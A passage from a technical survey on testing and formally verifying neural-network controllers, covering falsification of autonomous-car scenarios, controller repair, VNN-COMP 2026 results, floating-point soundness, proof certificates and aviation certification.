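| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

If fog and a white car together always cause a failure, test 4 reveals it. A failure that requires all three conditions would go unnoticed. Studies of conventional software suggest that testing combinations of two to four inputs exposes more than 90% of failures, though this may not hold for neural networks.

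For the street scene, the researchers limited each of the three continuous parameters to four values. This gives about 31 billion combinations, but 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs of parameter values.

The most promising of these tests become starting points for simulated annealing. This optimiser repeatedly changes the continuous parameters at random and runs the new scenario. It keeps changes that improve the result and occasionally accepts one that worsens it, which helps it escape local optima.

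Collisions were easy to find in this scene, so the researchers looked for borderline runs, in which the car barely misses something or hits it at very low speed. Such runs show designers where safe behaviour ends. To find them, the search minimised the absolute value of the robustness. The researchers compared three strategies over 20 trials each, with 200 simulations per trial. On average, purely random tests ended furthest from the borderline. A covering array followed by random values for the continuous parameters came closer, and a covering array followed by simulated annealing came closest. The comparison did not count how many failures each strategy found.

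### Testing the sensors as well as the car

In a follow-up study, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, added models of radar and lidar and wrote five STL requirements:

- The car does not collide with anything.
- A sensor detects a visible object within a set time.
- Errors in an object's estimated position do not stay large for too long.
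- A collision does not follow shortly after a period of poor detection.
- The car does not brake hard for long without a predicted collision, or repeatedly brake and release.

The detection requirement has the form

always: (visible and not detected) → eventually, within t1 seconds: (detected or no longer visible).

The second part allows for an object that disappears behind a parked car before the sensor has had enough time.

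In one scenario, a pedestrian again crosses in front of the car, which this time relies only on its camera. The covering array's 195 tests cover every three-way combination of the parameters that seemed most important (the car's speed and position in its lane, the pedestrian's speed and the model of the nearest parked car) and every pair of the others. For each requirement, simulated annealing then ran up to 300 more simulations to look for further failures, starting from the passing tests with the lowest robustness.

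| Requirement | Failures among the 195 tests | Further failures from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Timely detection | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after poor detection | 67 | 12 |

The covering array found most of the failures, and a third of its tests ended in a collision. The optimiser's search was harder because it started from tests the car had passed. The study did not include random testing, so it does not show how much either method helped in this scenario.

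A run can violate the last requirement only if it includes a collision, so the 67 violations in the last row must be the same runs as the 67 collisions in the first. Poor detection therefore preceded every collision in the covering array, but it may not have caused them all, because some of the tests were also physically demanding. The scenario places the car 1.4 seconds away from the pedestrian when the pedestrian is directly in front of it. At the highest speed, 30 m/s, this is 42 metres, but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 56 metres to stop.

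Unavoidable collisions are a general problem for falsification, because a search that controls another vehicle can steer it into the car under test. In another scenario, the car turns left at a junction while an oncoming driver runs a red light. The researchers searched this scenario only for collisions that followed poor detection, and found one within 58 simulations, although the car had a camera, radar and lidar. The perception system had estimated the oncoming car's position incorrectly, so the driving program predicted no collision and continued the turn.

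### Other ways to guide the search

Most falsifiers simulate each test from beginning to end. Elimelech and colleagues instead change the environment a little at a time, for example by moving one obstacle, and simulate only the part of the run that the change affects. If a car first senses the obstacle eight seconds into a ten-second run, only the last two seconds need to be simulated again. They use a standard motion-planning algorithm to choose which variant to change next. In tests on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural-network controller, this method performed better than the alternatives.

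FalsifAI, a tool by Zhenya Zhang and colleagues, also uses information from inside the controller. It records how neurons become active over successive control periods and prioritises tests that produce new patterns of activity. Robustness depends only on how the system behaves, so a search based on it alone may keep returning to similar runs and leave much of the network's behaviour untested. However, a test that produces new neuron activity is not necessarily closer to a failure, so FalsifAI combines this coverage measure with robustness.

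### What search and proof each lack

A falsifier can test almost any system that runs, including those that involve camera images, traffic and software whose code is unavailable, but there are too many possible tests to run them all. Each simulation in the 2019 study took about 40 seconds. At that rate, simulating all 31 billion combinations in the earlier street scene one after another would take about 40,000 years, and would still cover only four values of each continuous parameter.

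Random testing supports statistical conclusions. If 1,000 randomly chosen runs all succeed, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A controller that runs a million times could still fail up to about 3,000 times. An optimiser's tests are not a random sample, so its failure to find a counterexample does not support such an estimate.

A proof covers every starting state, including the rare ones, but only for a small, explicit model. The networks verified in ARCH-COMP have at most 12 inputs, while SqueezeDet processes a whole camera image. Proof and simulation both depend on how well the model matches reality. The racing car's simulator would have been no better than its verifier at predicting crashes caused by reflective walls, because neither included the missing laser readings.

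### Simulating before proving

The simplest way to combine simulation with proof is to run some simulations first and attempt a proof only if they reveal no violation. CORA does this, as does NNV for open-loop properties. CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier that samples starting states.

This order makes sense because an over-approximation that overlaps the forbidden region gives only an "unknown" verdict, while a single failing run can settle the question. In ARCH-COMP 2026, simulated runs refuted the airplane benchmark, the specification for the "more robust" double-pendulum controller and several VerticalCAS cases. Tools found each VerticalCAS failure in about 0.2 seconds or less. Sasaki and colleagues report the following times for the other two benchmarks.

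| Benchmark | CORA (s) | CROWN-Reach (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The failures in the table were easy to find, because both systems fail from the corner of the starting box where every uncertain variable is at its maximum. The double pendulum's box has 16 corners and the airplane's has 64, so a program that tried only the corners would have found both failures in at most 80 runs. JuliaReach's developers chose the starting point, so the tool's times do not include a search for it. The benchmarks therefore show that simulation can avoid a proof attempt that cannot succeed, but not that these tools can find rare failures.

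### Letting reachable sets direct the search

A verifier can also rule out parts of the search space before the simulations begin. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) does this for controllers that are short hand-written programs, using neural networks to model the plant and the specification.

A program with k branches can follow k^H different sequences of branches in H control cycles. Both of the programs they tested, one for a water tank and one for a car engine, have four branches. Over ten cycles, this gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences. RampoNN reduces the number as follows:

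1. A constraint solver finds the range of commands that each branch can issue.
2. A neural network trained to imitate the plant takes these ranges and gives bounds on the states that can follow. The method widens the bounds to allow for the network's prediction error, whose maximum it assumes is known.
3. A second network, built directly from the STL formula, converts those states into a range of robustness values.
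4. If the whole range is positive, every run that begins with this sequence is safe, and RampoNN discards them all. If the whole range is negative, it marks the sequence as unsafe. Otherwise, it extends the sequence by one cycle and repeats the analysis.
5. The falsifier S-TaLiRo, which Tuncali and colleagues also used, searches for failures among the sequences that remain.

If step 4 eliminates one of the four branches in the first cycle, a quarter of all sequences disappear at once.

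The method works only if the bounds are tight, so its networks use Bernstein polynomials as activation functions instead of ReLUs. A polynomial written in Bernstein form always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, which gives an immediate bound. The network for the specification needs minimums and maximums, and these can be written using absolute values:

min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2.

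RampoNN replaces |x| with a polynomial. On the interval from −1 to 1, the degree-2 version is (1 + x²)/2, whose Bernstein coefficients are 1, 0 and 1. It therefore lies between 0 and 1, as |x| does, but it differs from |x| by as much as 0.5, at x = 0. Higher-degree polynomials are more accurate. RampoNN widens the final range by a bound on this error.

For the engine, the researchers compared the computed sets with a box around ten million sampled outputs. With three layers of 256 neurons, the computed set had 3.9 times the volume of the box for a ReLU network and 2.4 times for a Bernstein network. With four layers of 2,048 neurons, the ratios were about 8,500 for the ReLU network and 7.7 for the Bernstein network.

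Each method in the final comparison had three hours per run, with horizons from two to ten cycles. S-TaLiRo without guidance timed out before finding any failure that depended on a long sequence. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks ruled out almost nothing and also timed out. Rampo, an earlier method from the same group that refines the tree of sequences without neural-network bounds, finished but found fewer failures. RampoNN found the most failures and reduced the search time by up to 98.27%.

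This is good evidence that reachable sets can make a search more efficient, with two reservations. RampoNN takes the plant's network as given, so an engineer who does not have one must also spend time training it. The ReLU version used α-CROWN, which does not do the input or neuron splitting that the leading verifiers depend on, so a stronger ReLU version might have ruled out more.

### Finding the images that matter

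For a system with a camera, analysis can help decide which images are worth testing. Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Sanjit Seshia introduced such a method in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). It analyses the system twice, first assuming that the perception network is always right and then that it is always wrong. The network's answers matter only in scenarios where the two outcomes differ, so the method searches those scenarios for images that the network misreads. It then simulates the whole system to see whether these errors cause a failure.

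Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 8 m/s² and has a test run of five seconds. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit any obstacle closer than that even with perfect perception, and it cannot reach an obstacle more than 100 metres away before the run ends. The network therefore needs analysis only for starting distances between 25 and 100 metres. An image misread at 60 metres is a candidate failure, but the car crashes only if the network keeps missing the obstacle until it is too late to stop, which a simulation can check.

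Tuncali and colleagues contrast this approach with their own, which searches the behaviour of the whole loop directly. Testing a single image takes much less computation than simulating a complete run, so the image-based approach can examine many more images. The direct search can find failures that develop over time, such as an object tracker gradually losing a pedestrian, even if no single image looks unusual. The 2018 and 2019 studies did not test the two approaches against each other, so they do not show which finds more failures for the same computing time.

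### Searching a learned copy of the system

Verifiers for neural networks can search a network much more thoroughly than a simulator can. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) therefore train a ReLU network to imitate the entire system, including its controller. Given a starting state, a sequence of inputs and a time, the network predicts the system's state at that time in one pass, so the verifier does not have to follow the control loop step by step.

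Their tool, FLEXIFAL, passes this network to existing verifiers, such as Reluplex and nnenum, or to attack algorithms that look for inputs a network misclassifies. If one of them finds a counterexample, FLEXIFAL runs it on the original system. If the system fails, the search ends. If it behaves safely, the network's prediction was wrong, and FLEXIFAL adds a constraint that excludes this false counterexample and searches again.

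Every reported failure is real, however poor the imitation is, because it has been checked on the original system. A proof about the imitation, however, establishes something about the original system only if the imitation's error has a proven bound. Suppose a verifier proves that an imitation of the cruise control system keeps at least 5 metres more than the safe gap. If the imitation's predictions of this margin are always within 2 metres of the truth, the real margin is at least 3 metres. A small error on the training runs does not guarantee such a bound, because the error may be larger on other runs.

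Building the imitation also takes a lot of computing time. Kundu and colleagues chose the size of each network by trial and error, based on how often it led to a confirmed counterexample, so the tuning required repeated searches. They therefore developed a second version that uses a decision tree, which takes less computation to train. The tree uses simple rules to divide the inputs into regions, and the rules that lead to unsafe outcomes show where to look for more failures.

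### Using a failed proof to repair the controller

A failed proof can also show where to change the controller, but the mistake may come long before the failure. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. At a distance of 26 metres, it can still stop with a metre to spare. If the controller holds the speed for one more period, the distance falls to 24 metres and, even with full braking from then on, the car hits the obstacle two seconds later at 4 m/s. The command to hold speed came more than 20 control periods before the impact, so correcting only the final commands would not prevent the collision.

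Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, a method that looks for the last command that could have been changed to avoid a failure. It computes reachable sets forwards until one overlaps the unsafe region, then tries other commands in the last control period. If none of them avoids the failure, it goes back one more period, and so on until it finds a safe continuation or runs out of earlier periods. It can also record states from which no allowed command prevents a failure, so that later searches can stop when they reach one.

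The controllers divide the state space into cells and issue a single command throughout each cell. Changing the command in one cell does not change the commands in the others. Two failures may require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one command per cell that prevents all the failures found so far. ReachECO then recomputes the reachable sets with the new commands. The process always ends, either with a proof that the repaired controller is safe or with the result "unknown". Retraining on counterexamples is not guaranteed to end, because correcting one mistake can introduce others.

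The researchers compared several repair methods on a car that must not run into a slower car up to 100 metres ahead. Some methods started with the full set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, while others started with only the rule that the cars must not touch. Times and changes are averages over five controllers.

| Repair method | Unavoidable collisions known | Proved safe | Time (s) | Behaviour changed |
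|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Retraining, checked with BBReach | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9% |
| Retraining, checked with N³V | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 | 12.6% |
| Retraining with STLGym | no | no | 47 | 41.4% |

STLGym retrains a controller using STL robustness as the reward, but none of its controllers was safe in every simulated run. ReachECO proved all of its repaired controllers safe for unlimited time. However, when it ran without knowledge of the unavoidable collisions, it considered only full braking as an alternative command, and choosing that command in advance requires some understanding of the task.

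The comparison is also uneven because the methods in the third and last rows repaired ordinary ReLU networks, which are harder to verify than cells with fixed commands. Another method, REASSURE, added a small patch to a ReLU network and changed only 1.2% of its behaviour, but N³V could not check the patched network.

Kresse and colleagues also repaired controllers for the docking spacecraft, whose 40-second benchmark is still unproved in ARCH-COMP. They proved that each of three controllers keeps the spacecraft safe until it docks, from a starting region that includes the benchmark's. One of the three needed no repair. Another had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs, and ReachECO made it safe in just over an hour by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. These results suggest that choosing a controller that is easy to analyse can matter more than improving the verifier,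 but they do not solve the ARCH-COMP benchmark, whose controller is an ordinary tanh network.

The last test involved a car that must pass two obstacles. Its original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe and found a possible collision at the third time step. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change 39 cells and prove the repaired controller safe. The simulated runs almost never entered some of these cells. Either the simulations missed a rare failure, or the over-approximation included a collision that could not happen. Kresse and colleagues did not determine which, so the repair may have changed behaviour that was already safe.

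### Comparisons at equal cost

In theory, a computer that divides its time equally between a falsifier and a verifier, and stops when one of them succeeds, takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two would have taken alone. This limit is useful because an engineer does not know beforehand whether the controller is safe.

Few experiments so far have tested whether the two methods can do better by sharing information. The three-hour comparison by Tsujio and colleagues comes closest to a fair test. It shows that search guided by reachable sets can beat unguided search within the same time limit, but it covers only two systems, neither with a neural-network controller. ReachECO's results compare ways to repair a controller, and the types of controller differ. Sasaki and colleagues do not report how CORA or CROWN-Reach would perform without simulation, although switching it off and rerunning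 the benchmarks would be a simple experiment.

For the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran's backward search found a near collision at a much higher speed than any in their random simulations of encounters between aircraft with different vertical speeds. Exact analysis can therefore find failures that random testing misses. But Bak and Tran did not try a falsifier guided by robustness, which might have needed far fewer simulations.

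A convincing comparison would run a guided falsifier, a verifier and a combination of the two on the same neural-network controllers and specifications, with the same computing time. That time would include training imitations and tuning settings. The comparison would also need controllers whose failures are rare and lie away from the corners of the starting set, because a few simulations are enough to find other failures. ARCH-COMP could host it, but currently runs falsification and the verification of neural-network controllers as separate categories with different benchmarks.

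## How far the verifiers can be trusted

A verifier is itself a program, and a bug or a rounding error can make it report a false property as proved. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer.

### Scores and penalties in VNN-COMP 2026

With 10 points for a correct answer and a deduction of 150 for a wrong one, a guess pays off on average only if it is at least 94% likely to be right. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and count a negative total as zero. They then add up the 24 benchmarks of the regular track. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

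| Place | Tool | Score | Solved (of 3,373) | Penalties | Benchmarks with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | – |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | – |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | sat_relu |
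| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | sat_relu |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | dist_shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | cGAN |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |

If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" in its 94 penalised cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

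The organisers penalise tools both for "proving" properties that are false and for reporting violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes many of its penalties to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The bug made correct "falsified" verdicts look wrong, which is much less dangerous than a false proof.

The competition report does not explain why NeuralSAT and nnenum were penalised, but the totals narrow down the possibilities. Most of these penalties come from safeNLP, which tests whether small networks classify sentences correctly when the wording changes. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 of its instances, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the 418, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties concern true properties and at least 58 concern false ones. Each penalty on a false property came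 from either a false proof or a counterexample that failed the organisers' check, but the totals don't show which.

The second explanation is plausible because the rules for counterexamples became stricter in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for the 2025 competition, in which NeuralSAT came second. This does not rule out false proofs, but these totals alone are not enough to call NeuralSAT or nnenum unsound.

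### How rounding changes an answer

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while a computer rounds the result of each operation. The order of the operations can then affect the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a neuron has to compute

ReLU(100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100).

The exact answer is 0.8. If the computer works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after adding each 0.4 and ends with 0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101 and ends with 1. A proof in exact arithmetic that the output is at least 0.5 would be correct, but a program that works from left to right would still violate the property.

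The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so its errors are smaller, but they arise in the same way. Adding 1 twice to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. Programs that run neural networks often rearrange sums for speed, and the usual file format for networks, ONNX, doesn't specify the order of additions.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a real activation function, SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 the result falls to about 0.93749994. The error arises when the computer adds 1 to |x|. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so the computer rounds the denominator from 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381,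 which makes the fraction slightly too small.

Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations may lead it to "prove" something false about the exact network. Or the proof may be correct for the exact network but fail for the program that runs on the machine, because that program also rounds.

Verifiers usually guard against the first problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but their 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs. In that year's competition they ran PyRAT on a machine with a GPU, unlike in 2025, so the guarantee may not cover all of its 2026 answers.

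A safety margin helps with rounding error in the deployed program. If a verifier proves u ≤ 2 for the small network from the earlier sections and the specification only requires u ≤ 2.5, the deployed program is safe as long as its total rounding error stays below 0.5. Engineers still need a bound on that error, but it can be a crude one. Properties with no margin are more difficult because even a small rounding error could violate them.

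Another option is to verify the program code itself, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. The tools have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, but they are still far from able to check the controllers in the previous sections.

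### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by up to a fixed tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

For the small network with both inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of u is 2, so a verifier can prove the property u ≤ 2.0001. Another tool might return the point x1 = 1.0001, x2 = 0, where u = 2.0002. This point lies just outside the allowed square, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs it would count as a counterexample, even though the original property is true. With that tolerance, the tool is in effect checking the property over a slightly larger square.

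Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the output. The small output tolerance described for the non-linear cruise benchmark still applies. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so using a different program might change the verdict on a borderline case.

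If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to show a valid counterexample, and a single valid counterexample outweighs any number of claimed proofs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) states that the competition settles such disagreements by majority vote, but the 2025 and 2026 rules don't include a vote.

### Tests with known answers

This rule exposes a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample; otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks whose answers they know in advance.

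*SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Its designers trained each network to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct answers almost everywhere else. They also made these points hard to find with the usual gradient-based attacks. This matters because most verifiers run such an attack first and skip their proof-producing code if it succeeds.

The 2026 competition used a version of the benchmark with two networks and 60 instances. Five tools each proved 14 properties, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to another 45. It received a penalty on the remaining instance, although its developers had proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and had no penalties. PyRAT found only seven and CORA none, but both avoided penalties by leaving the other instances undecided, as a sound tool should when it cannot find the answer.

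The sat_relu benchmark, which encodes logic puzzles with known answers, is demanding for a different reason. The specification requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0, and a solution to the puzzle produces exactly 1 and 0, which leaves no margin. If a verifier computes an upper bound of 0.9999999 for the first output, it will wrongly conclude that the puzzle has no solution. Such rounding could explain SuperSimple's 14 penalties, although nobody has reported their cause.

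*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers* covers the opposite case, properties that are true but hard to prove. Its framework, VeriStress-GT, generates networks with a mathematical proof that they are robust, and lets the user adjust the difficulty. Any counterexample a tool reports for such a network must be wrong. The framework can also show the difficulty at which a verifier stops finding proofs, which is hard to measure on ordinary benchmarks because an unsolved property may be false.

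A verifier can also test its own bounds while it runs. ACT compares them with the values that neurons take on sample inputs. In the small network, the point (1, 1) gives a1 = 2, so a computed range of [0, 1.5] for a1 would reveal a bug. This check takes little compute, but it can miss a bound that is wrong only at inputs that were not sampled.

### Verdicts that nobody can check

A 2026 result shows the limits of scoring by comparison. On a benchmark of 200 robustness properties for small vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 as proved, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

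ACT received a perfect score and may have a much better method for transformers. But a program that printed "proved" every time would have received the same score, because no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers.

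SobolBox raises the same difficulty. Its developer acknowledges that its "proved" verdicts rest on sampling, yet the competition credited it with 204 of them. On the cGAN benchmark, it received two penalties and credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

### Proof certificates

The remedy is to require evidence for both kinds of answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. For a proof, the verifier has to record why each case is impossible.

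*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how a verifier based on linear constraints and case splits can record a proof of its result. The proof is a tree that follows the splits. At each leaf, the verifier stores a multiplier for each constraint. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results must produce a contradiction. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

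For the small network and the property u ≤ 2.5, the solver assumes u ≥ 2.5 and splits the problem into the three cases from the section on constraint solving. The certificate could look like this:

| Case | What is known about u | Bounds to add, with multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off | u ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x1 ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x2 ≤ 1) | u ≤ 2 |
| First on, second off | u = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | u ≤ 2 |
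| Both on | u = 2x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | u ≤ 2 |

Each result contradicts u ≥ 2.5. A separate program, the checker, confirms that every split includes both the "on" and the "off" case, then does the multiplications and additions. It does not need to search or have any information about how the verifier chose its splits. The first row also uses the upper side of the ReLU's triangle, which depends on the range of x1 − x2. The certificate must include such steps as lemmas, which the checker must also confirm.

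If a rounding error made the verifier wrongly close a case, the sum at that leaf does not produce a contradiction, and the checker warns the user. The checker's own arithmetic is more stable because it needs no division.

Certificates can be very large. A counterexample is always short, but no known method gives short proofs for all true properties of ReLU networks, and finding one would settle the open question of whether NP equals coNP. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex needed 1.5 million case splits for property 1, so the proof tree would have roughly as many leaves. Each leaf needs a multiplier for each of about 300 equations. At eight bytes per number, that is about 3.7 gigabytes before any lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for smaller proofs of the same result.

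Checking a leaf takes much less work than finding it, because the checker only combines equations that the solver had to search through. But there are just as many leaves to check, so a problem with billions of cases needs billions of checks. The Lyapunov proof for the drone with a lidar involved examining 2.7 billion boxes, and recording them would take 270 gigabytes even at 100 bytes each.

Tools based on bound propagation could store less by leaving more of the computation to the checker. Any slope α between 0 and 1 and any non-negative β give a valid bound, so the verifier could record only the final values of α and β, and the checker could recompute the bound once without repeating the optimisation.

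### Who checks the checker

A checker can also have bugs, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the one built into the verifier Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic. But the checker is much smaller than the verifier, so proving it correct is realistic.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) set out to build a certified checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The checker uses exact arithmetic, which is slower, so it offers several modes that trade some reliability for speed. In the later version, from *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), the checker accepts a lemma only if a ReLU links the two variables and the new bound follows from the old one. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues argue that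 the checker gives stronger, independent guarantees for Marabou's proofs. It could also let people use network verifiers inside interactive theorem provers, which already accept results from other solvers in this way.

TorchLean, a similar project, uses the theorem prover Lean. According to its *Verification* guide, outside tools such as α,β-CROWN can search for a proof by any method and export the result, and Lean then checks a precisely stated condition on the exported file. A tool's answer that is only imported, without such a check, does not become a theorem.

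Even a perfect checker confirms only that the constraints have no solution, not that they describe the right network or property. It would miss a mistake in translating the network file into equations. The checker also uses exact arithmetic, so its result applies to the network as computed without rounding. The rounding errors of the deployed program need a separate argument.

VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking proofs. Checking certificates for NeuralSAT's safeNLP answers would show whether any of its penalties were for false proofs.

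### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built in two months with Claude Code, makes the question more pressing. They mostly used the model Claude Opus 4.8. The tool finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, which draws on years of published research, and it received no penalties in either track. Wehbe and Bak are also on the team behind nnenum, which came eleventh with 58 penalties. (That comparison is not quite fair, since nnenum ran without a graphics processor and supports fewer kinds of network.)

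Vibecheck mostly combines techniques that were already public, though its developers say its fast branch-and-bound solver may be new. The result suggests that programming effort is no longer much of an obstacle to building a competitive verifier, at least for people who know the field as well as Bak does. A team with an unusual plant or network might now write its own verifier instead of waiting for an existing tool to support it.

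Vibecheck reported 1,947 properties as proved, and no other tool found a valid counterexample to any of them. That is good evidence for these benchmarks, but many of them had appeared in earlier competitions, so the developers could test their code on them throughout the two months. A bug that affects only other kinds of network would not have shown up. Agreement with α,β-CROWN is also weaker evidence than agreement with an unrelated tool would be, because both tools use similar relaxations and could share a mistake.

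*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares the evidence that different techniques produce. Formal verification gives machine-checkable proofs, while language-model agents give counterexamples and explanations but make things up. In Vojdani's example, a model had to build and validate a program, but a demonstration of the program already gave unexpected output.

Users of a hand-written verifier can place some trust in its programmers' understanding of each part, but perhaps nobody has read every line of a machine-written one. This matters less when the verifier produces certificates, because a correct checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who or what wrote the verifier. Certificates also make it safer to let an AI system keep optimising the search, since a new bug could slow the search or produce a rejected certificate but could not get a false proof accepted. The people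 responsible then only need to examine the checker and the statement it checks, which are far shorter than the verifier.

### What a proof could count for in aviation

In aviation, the developer has to convince a regulator as well as other researchers. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a joint report on using formal methods for this purpose. Collins also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP, with three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken during flight. These estimates help airlines schedule maintenance and could also inform pilots.

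The specifications cover robustness to changes of 5% to 40% in some of the inputs, monotonicity, and rules requiring the estimate to lie in a certain range under certain conditions. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17, so finding an answer is no longer the limiting factor at this size.

A regulator cares whether a verifier's answer can replace some other evidence. For conventional aircraft software, DO-333, a supplement to the standard DO-178C, allows formal proofs to replace some tests. If a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C also requires developers to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE intend a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to cover products that use machine learning.

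Qualifying a verifier such as α,β-CROWN would be a large task, because its results also depend on the machine-learning library PyTorch and the software that runs the graphics processor. If the verifier produced certificates, a developer could argue that only the certificate checker needs to be qualified, because it checks the verifier's output. The developer would still have to show that the proof applies to the onboard program's rounded arithmetic.
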